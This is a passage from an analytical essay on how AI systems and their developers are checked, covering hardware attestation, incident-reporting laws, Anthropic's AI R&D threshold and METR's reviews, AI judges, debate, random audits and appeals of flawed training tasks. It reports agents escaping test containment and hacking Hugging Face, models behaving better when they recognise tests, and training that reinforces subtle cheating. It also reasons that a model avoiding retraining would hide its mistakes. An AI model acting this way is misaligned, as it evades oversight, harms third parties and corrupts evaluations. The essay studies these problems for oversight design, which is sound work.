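If everything matches, the inspector has good evidence that a genuine chip is running approved software. To learn what the chip is working on, the inspector needs that software to keep records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep the data, the code and a full record of the training run. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training from one snapshot and check whether it leads to the next. A developer who had secretly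 trained a different model would need a fake training record that passed this test.

These checks can show that a particular computation ran on a particular device, but not what it was for. The same training run might produce a model that finds software flaws for a hospital's security team or for a gang that attacks hospitals.

Attestation also cannot reveal chips that nobody has declared. Suppose a company lists 10,000 chips, all of which return perfect reports, but keeps another 2,000 in an unlisted building. No inspector will send those 2,000 a random number, and the company's reports will still look complete. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford, examines a harder version of this problem, in which governments have to check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. Besides signed records from declared data centers, governments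 would need ways to look for undeclared ones, such as chip sales records, electricity use, inspections and reports from insiders. Each of these methods again relies on people's honesty and competence.

An operator with physical access to the chips may also be able to forge attestations. Attestation in the cloud protects a customer from a computer's operator, who usually has a business reason to behave, but in a compliance check the operator is the suspect and has the chips in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue described TEE.fail, an attack on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read data passing between the processor and its memory, extracted signing keys and forged attestations. The forgeries pass every signature check because they are signed with genuine keys.

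### Incidents, audits and the research exemption

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Three of the four parts of the definition require actual harm: injury or death after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

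The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much judgment this takes. No injuries have been reported, so only the deception clause could apply. OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking, but not the hacking of another company. The agents escaped their containment, but it is debatable whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI, and the law gives no figure for "materially." Even someone with complete logs of the agents' actions would need judgment to answer these questions. The developer's own staff have to answer them first, because the state may not hear of an incident that they decide not to report.

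New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same term and cuts the deadline for reporting an incident to 72 hours. According to the governor's office, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred. A computer could enforce that limit to the second, but on that reading, a company that took three weeks to decide that an incident had occurred might still report on time.

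A company may use a term differently in different documents. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. Software that compared the report with the statute would first need to distinguish the two meanings.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An outside auditor has less reason than the company's staff to excuse a failure, but somebody has to decide who counts as independent and how much of the company's information the auditor can see and publish.

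OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, but it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that this exemption covers such testing. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

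The Act defines real-world testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. The agents were outside the laboratory, but nobody meant them to be, so a company could argue that it never ran a real-world test. The Commission could reply that an exemption for laboratory work makes no sense once the agents have broken into someone else's computers. As with Fuller's truck in the park, both sides could agree on everything the agents did and still disagree about whether the rule applies, and a court may have to decide.

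### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Companies also write rules for themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety commitments, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could lead models to improve faster than people can make them safe. Anthropic itself defines the threshold, collects most of the measurements and decides whether its models have met it.

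Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that there are two ways to meet the policy's threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years did before. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further. The policy applies if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" such a doubling.

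Checking whether AI progress has doubled in speed requires a unit of progress and a baseline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

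The best estimate is thus close to a doubling, but the data also fit a much smaller speed-up. The tests behind such estimates are also becoming less useful. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities." Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR has the same difficulty with public models.

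Asking researchers how much faster they work is no substitute for measuring progress itself. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress, and Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better algorithms, so Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress on their own. Discovering better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labor, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra suggests a figure of about ten because good ideas also become harder to find.

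Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold speed-up, which fits surprisingly well. But such reports have looked inflated before. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and estimated, with low confidence, that the real gain was closer to 1.55-fold.

### From "very low" to "met"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. A METR (2026) review found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion. The evidence included a staff survey, which METR thought provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see.

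In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which the company was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

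METR's argument is stronger. A factor of 1.97 falls short of a doubling by 0.03 years of progress at the old pace, or about eleven days, and no measurement in this field is nearly that precise. "Less than two" was accurate, but it suggested a clear margin. Still, the error was modest. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, and found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that it had not.

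Anthropic's next statements appeared in a prospectus for investors, and Zinner traces how they changed between versions. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On November 2 it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A document published the day before had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the pace of the company's research.

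Anthropic has a good reason for acting on expectations. Much of the evidence, in its words, "is derived from lagging indicators." By the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is months old, and a company that waited for proof would take precautions too late. A crop contract could likewise pay out in June on a forecast of drought, when the farmer could still use the money for irrigation. But the farmer and the insurer would then have to trust the forecaster as well as the rain gauge, and nobody could check the forecast until the summer was over.

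Anthropic's forecast is hard to examine even by that standard. The company hasn't said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing some material, including forecasts for future models. Cotra concluded from the public version of the report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in its assessment and didn't see the unredacted report. The conclusion matches the company's verdict but has a different basis, progress that has already happened.

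Declaring the threshold met was, on the whole, the cautious choice, since it commits Anthropic to more precautions. The company plans to record critical AI development work, use AI to look for threats from insiders (including AI systems), and publish reports for outside review. But the declaration may also have benefits for the company, since readers of a prospectus may welcome news that its products are improving twice as fast. The policy only recommends the more demanding measures, for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. Meeting the threshold therefore triggers more monitoring and reporting, but management still decides whether to slow down.

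### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR could contradict Anthropic because it had seen the private report. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

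According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets evaluators examine that information and publish their conclusions. Under the new terms, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

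These terms are stronger than the previous ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their October review of another part of its August report. But Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR's later assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." This is a serious reason, because the best evidence that AI speeds up research probably includes details of how it does so, and publishing them could spread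 the acceleration that the threshold is meant to catch.

The public has to rely on METR's judgment in place of the evidence. This matters more than usual because METR also reports that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers know how METR's staff weighed that material, but another team might have weighed it differently, and outsiders can't test that.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to the company, is too small and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center with staff from AI labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has since answered part of this criticism by publicly calling Anthropic's August report understated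 and describing the scale of the redactions. The point about authority still stands, because METR can only publish its findings and hope that people respond, whereas a bank examiner's findings have the power of the state behind them.

### Cars and models that recognize a test

An inspector with full access can still measure the wrong thing if the system behaves differently during the inspection. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software designed to behave differently during emissions tests. American regulators tested cars indoors, on rollers, with a fixed sequence of speeds. The software detected the test from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and then ran the pollution controls in full. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

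The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and the cars were clean while on the rollers. But the rule was meant to limit pollution on the road, so the test was useful only if the cars behaved the same way there as in the laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. After more than a year of questions from regulators, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide.

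Language models can learn from their training to recognize when they are being tested, without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognize an emissions test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

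Recognizing a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that it can. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, models took fewer covert actions if they believed they were being tested than if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests, and may not carry over to ordinary use.

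Models' recognition of tests remained a problem in 2026. In January, Apollo examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It saw no flagrant misbehavior in preliminary tests, but the model remarked so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results about how the model would behave elsewhere. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because designing better experiments would have taken too long. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

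## Ways to protect the trusted judgment

Road tests exposed Volkswagen's cheating because they didn't share the weakness of the laboratory tests. Extra judges can protect an enforcement scheme in the same way, as long as they don't all make the same mistakes.

### More judges

The benefit of using several judges depends on their errors being independent. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 99.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, their majority is right only 90% of the time.

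*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested how independent AI judges are. Three language models from different companies answered 1,189 questions that the prediction market Kalshi had already settled. For each question, each model received the market's rules and up to ten web sources, then answered yes or no and stated its confidence.

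Each model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but it was right only 82.9% of the time. Giving more weight to confident answers raised this to 83.4%, only 12 more correct answers than the best single model. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent.

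Some of the shared errors came from missing evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a particular season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned it, so all three models answered no. Kota gave the models identical sources to compare their reasoning, and separate searches might have made their errors more independent. In other cases the models misjudged evidence they had. Another question was whether a new law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. All three models found figures implying about $825 billion, but answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

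Kota suggests letting the models settle the easy questions and sending the rest to people. Agreement and confidence together are a good guide to which questions are easy:

| Models' answers | Questions | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| All agree, high average confidence | 563 | 97.9% |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% |
| Two against one | 211 | 57.8% |

Checking only for disagreement would miss more than half of the errors. The majority got 203 questions wrong, and all three models agreed on 114 of them. Adding the confidence test leaves about 12 errors among the questions that people never see, but it sends people more than half of all the questions. The combined test protects better against accidents than against attacks. Someone who planted a convincing false report where all the models would read it could make them agree on the wrong answer with high confidence, and no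 person would review the case.

### AI judges and a contested answer key

An AI judge could also replace the UMA token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models with web search to decide 259 disputed markets that already had a final result. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, matched UMA's ruling in 232 markets (89.58%), and the weakest matched it in 71%.

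The study treats UMA's rulings as the correct answers, so a model that rejected a false ruling, like the one on the Ukrainian minerals deal, would be marked wrong. The model agreed with UMA 89.58% of the time. If UMA was wrong in 13 of the 259 markets, the model could have been right in as many as 245 (94.6%), if it disagreed with UMA in all 13, or as few as 219 (84.6%), if it repeated all 13 errors. Where the dispute was about the meaning of a word, as with Zelensky's suit, agreement mostly measures whether the model reads the word as the voters did.

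The score may also be too high because the models could have found UMA's decision through a web search, even though the researchers told them to use only information from before it. A better test would use disputes that later evidence settled beyond doubt, or have experts with no bets on the outcome decide the cases without knowing UMA's answer.

The researchers also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that disputes depend mainly on later events and conflicting reports. If so, a platform can't reserve its human judges in advance for the questions that will need them.

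In *Can artificial intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, Caldarelli accepts that AI can filter out suspicious data, rank sources and extract facts from news reports. But he calls the AI "an additional trust dependency," because users have to trust it as well as the sources. The AI may also need another oracle to deliver its answer to the blockchain.

The best reply to Caldarelli's objection is that the number of things a scheme trusts is a poor measure of its risk. Suppose 2% of the reports sent to a contract are false, and an AI filter holds back 70% of those for a person to check. If that person decides correctly, the contract acts on false reports 0.6% of the time instead of 2%. If the filter misses every false report, the contract is no worse off than it was without the filter. The objection is stronger when the filter can reject reports by itself, because an attacker could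 then use it to block true ones.

An AI judge can also replace a trusted party instead of adding one. Many of UMA's voters had bets on the markets they judged. A model with published weights and instructions has no bets, and anyone can rerun it on the same evidence to look for errors. Caldarelli himself cites a prototype that detected fraud with 92% accuracy, compared with 78% for a conventional oracle, and he allows that future studies may find AI fact-checkers better than systems like UMA. False sources would mislead AI and human judges alike.

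### Debate before a human judge

A person who cannot judge an AI system's answer unaided may be able to judge it after hearing another AI system attack it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed using such debates to train AI systems in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems argue for different answers in short turns, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the system that won.

The lease summary from the discussion of reward models shows why this could help. If one system's answer is that the tenant can leave early without paying, the other can quote the clause that imposes a penalty, so the judge reads one clause instead of twenty pages. In an idealized mathematical version, a judge who can check only short arguments can settle far harder questions by hearing a debate than by examining one system's answer. In an early experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten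 digit identified it 59.4% of the time. When two AI systems with opposing answers chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that the judge can recognize a good refutation. A judge who prefers a confident tone to a quotation would train both systems to sound confident. The evidence also has to be genuine. In the digit experiment, the debaters could choose pixels but not change them, whereas a system arguing about a lease could invent a clause unless the judge or software checked the text.

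A dishonest system might also bury its error in an argument so long that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability to dispute, and the process repeats on that smaller claim until a person can judge what is left. The estimator only has to avoid giving probabilities that the prover can show to be wrong, which it can do without finding the error.

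They prove that an honest system can win this game without much more computing power than its opponent, provided that small changes in the probabilities don't change the main answer much. Some arguments don't meet this condition. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true, it has a 90% chance of being right when each step is 99.9% certain, but only a 37% chance when each is 99% certain. A person would struggle to tell 99.9% certainty from 99%.

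The experimental evidence is mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed claims about COVID-19 more accurately after reading two AI systems argue opposite sides than after consulting a single AI adviser. Kota instead let the three AI judges read one another's reasoning and change their answers. Accuracy was 76%, lower than that of any model working alone, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to drop correct answers.

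Kota's figures don't support that explanation. The models changed only 88 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The OpenAI model lost the most from these changes, a net ten answers, or less than one percentage point, yet it finished eight points below its score working alone. Most of the drop must therefore have occurred before the models read one another's arguments, for some reason the study doesn't identify. The experiment suggests that discussion helped about as often as it hurt. But it had no human judge, and the models weren't trained to expose each other's errors, so it provides little evidence about the 2018 proposal.

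### Penalties and random audits

Judges who might cheat can be kept honest without anyone checking all their work. Suppose a judge gains 10 from a false report. An auditor checks a random share q of the reports, and a judge caught cheating loses the gain and pays a penalty of 40. On average, a false report earns

(1 − q) × 10 − q × 40 = 10 − 50q

This is negative when q is above 0.2, so the auditor has to check more than 20% of reports. In general, the audit rate has to exceed the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty. A penalty of 990 would reduce the required rate to 1%, but few judges may have that much to lose, and a mistaken audit would ruin an honest judge.

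The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every false report. An auditor who recognizes only half of them has to check more than 40% of all reports. One who recognizes fewer than a fifth can't deter cheating at this penalty even by checking every report. The audits must also be unpredictable, since a judge who knows which reports the auditor will read can cheat on the others.

A penalty works differently on a token holder, a company and an AI model. A token holder can weigh the possible fine against the gain before voting. A company can do the same, although the manager responsible may have left by the time the fine arrives. A model usually owns nothing to confiscate. Caldarelli describes a system by the company Supra in which each AI agent must lock up a deposit that it forfeits for false answers. In practice, this gives whoever runs the agent a reason to choose and supervise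 the model carefully. The size of the deposit won't change the model's answers unless the deposit affects its training or instructions.

During training, a penalty is a low score that makes the behavior less likely in future, whether or not the model could foresee the penalty. Caldarelli argues that reinforcement learning makes AI agents respond to incentives more predictably than people do. But training responds to each way of cheating separately. Suppose the auditor checks 25% of a model's answers and recognizes 90% of obvious cheating but only 10% of subtle cheating. With the same gain and penalty as before, obvious cheating loses 1.25 points on average, while subtle cheating earns 8.75. Training would discourage obvious cheating and reinforce subtle cheating, much as OpenAI's experimental agent learned to cheat without writing about it.

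After training, a developer could threaten to withdraw or retrain a model that misbehaves. The threat would work only if the model acted to avoid being withdrawn or retrained, and such a model would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

### A few human judgments for many cases

People can use their time to choose a judge as well as to audit other judges' work. Suppose an insurer has photographs of 1,000 damaged fields and an assessor with time to inspect 100. Several teams build models that estimate the damage to all 1,000. The insurer picks the model closest to the assessor's 100 estimates and uses it for the other 900. The teams don't know which fields the assessor will inspect, so they have to do well on all of them. Supporters of such competitions call the method distilled human judgment.

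The winner's score will be partly luck, as with the highest-scoring of 100 summaries. If 30 models would each match the assessor on 80% of all the fields, the best of them will typically match about 88 of the 100 in the sample. The insurer needs a second sample to estimate how often the winner would match the assessor across all the fields.

Ethereum supporters have used the method to divide money among open-source software projects, in an experiment called Deep Funding. Jurors compared pairs of projects and said which was more valuable to Ethereum and by how much. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the trial run attracted 30 entries, and the organizers divided the money using the winning model's predictions. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons by 51 jurors and found 89% agreement when the projects were very different but only 63% when they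 were similar. Thinking longer didn't improve the jurors' decisions.

With so few judgments, each one carries a lot of weight. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of a later version of the jurors' software, describes a juror who rated the programming language Solidity 999 times as valuable as a related tool called Remix. Combined with the other comparisons, that answer gave Solidity about a quarter of all the funding. The software never showed jurors the effect of their answers, so nobody knows whether this juror intended that result.

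The later version used more AI to make judging easier. It showed jurors project summaries and a model's suggested answer. A harder task was dividing the credit for a project among the software components it uses. For this, an AI system filled in all the shares, and the project's maintainers corrected the ones they disagreed with, perhaps four to seven per project. Maintainers found this much less tiring than starting from scratch.

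Anas, a contestant, guessed in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that most jurors would edit only a few of the AI's suggested shares, and therefore built a model around the AI's original numbers. In another contestant's model, the AI's ranking of the components accounted for 60% of the importance of all the inputs. A model can thus win partly by copying the AI system that influenced the jurors, and much of the human judgment it appears to match may be AI suggestions that nobody changed. Jurors could prevent this by answering a random sample of questions before seeing any suggestions.

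The sample also has to stay secret. The contest covered 83 projects, but its public leaderboard scored only three, and the organizers published the jury's answers for those about a week before the contest ended. One contestant studied a model's mistakes on the three projects and wrote new instructions to correct them. The model's leaderboard error fell from 0.36 to 0.075, but this shows very little about how it would do on the other 80 projects.

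In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose a prediction market instead of a contest. Traders bet on how much credit a jury would give each project, and the jury then evaluates only some of the projects. If traders can't tell which projects the jury will choose, they have to price them all carefully. Anyone who suspects manipulation can pay for a jury to evaluate a project. The designers expect this to be rare because the possibility alone should deter manipulators, as with a random audit.

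Traders profit by predicting the jury's decision, including its biases. The designers therefore suggest hiding the jurors' identities until trading ends, so that traders who don't know the biases will do best by estimating the true value. This should keep traders from betting on one juror's peculiar tastes, but it won't keep them from betting on a bias that most possible jurors share, such as a preference for famous projects, because they can predict that without knowing who the jurors are.

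### Physicians who step back in stages

Utah is testing another way to save experts' time, in which physicians check everything at first and then gradually less. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot by the company Nolla Health, whose AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a sample each week.

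The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases, but this figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were. The first stage is also too small to detect rare dangers. If the AI made a dangerous choice for one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance that it made none among the first 100. The pilot's safety therefore depends heavily on limits that people set in advance. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. Checking afterward is reasonable for a cream that a patient can stop using, but it would be much riskier for a drug that can do lasting harm with one dose.

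An earlier Utah pilot, which has published some results, uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* announced the system in January 2026. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review its output for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterward.

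According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a physician wanted more information first, a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure is less reassuring than it looks. Second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first physician objected, so their opinions could only raise the figure. They sided with the AI in about two-thirds of those cases, which suggests that physicians often disagree. If they had also reviewed the renewals that the first physician approved, they might have objected to some. The physicians also worked for Doctronic and based their decisions on information the AI had gathered. If a patient left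 out a drug they were taking and the AI didn't ask, the reviewer might not notice the omission. The state has started an independent review, which addresses the conflict of interest but will help with missing facts only if the reviewers can consult other records or the patients.

Physicians also thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew, and the company says it can adjust the system to approve more. The earlier results would then be a weaker guide to the adjusted system's safety, so it would be prudent to bring back fuller review for a while.

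People disagree about who should decide when physicians can reduce their involvement. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the renewal program, which it had learned about only after the system was in use. The state continued the program and set up a joint working group with the board.

### A right of appeal

All these remedies help a judge catch errors in someone else's work. But sometimes the judge or the task is at fault, and the system being judged is the first to encounter the problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were often stuck on tasks that may have been impossible, with no safe way to give up.

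Developers could instead let a model appeal a flawed training task. Suppose a model has to repair a program, but the program's files are missing. The model stops work, submits a specific complaint with evidence, such as a listing of the empty folder, and estimates how likely the appeal is to succeed. A separate AI verifier checks the claim. If it can't decide, it passes the appeal to a verifier with more computing power, and the hardest cases go to a person. A successful appeal cancels the task, so the model isn't penalized for failing it.

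Without further rules, a model could escape every difficult task by claiming that it was impossible. The probability estimate is there to discourage this. Training penalizes the model by the square of the difference between its estimate and the result, a measure called the Brier score, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Suppose an appeal really has a 30% chance. If the model estimates 30%, its average penalty is

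0.3 × (1 − 0.3)² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

If the model gives an estimate of 90%, the average penalty rises to 0.57. The model does best by giving its true estimate, and a verifier can then deal quickly with the appeals that are unlikely to succeed.

A model could still avoid the penalty by never appealing. Developers would therefore need to ask it for an estimate at random moments, including when it had chosen not to appeal, and plant some tasks they know are impossible. The planted tasks would have to vary, or the model might learn to recognize them and appeal only on those. The same procedure could handle complaints about a faulty grader, such as one that rejects a correct answer because of its format.

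Appeals would make cheating less attractive by giving the model another option when a task is impossible, and developers would learn about faults in their tests. But nobody has shown experimentally that the full procedure works, and a model that can solve a task honestly may still find cheating easier. The Brier score also rewards a model for predicting the ruling, whether or not the ruling is right. If the person who makes the final ruling wrongly rejects every complaint about a certain kind of fault, a well-trained model will learn to give those complaints almost no chance of success, and may stop making them.
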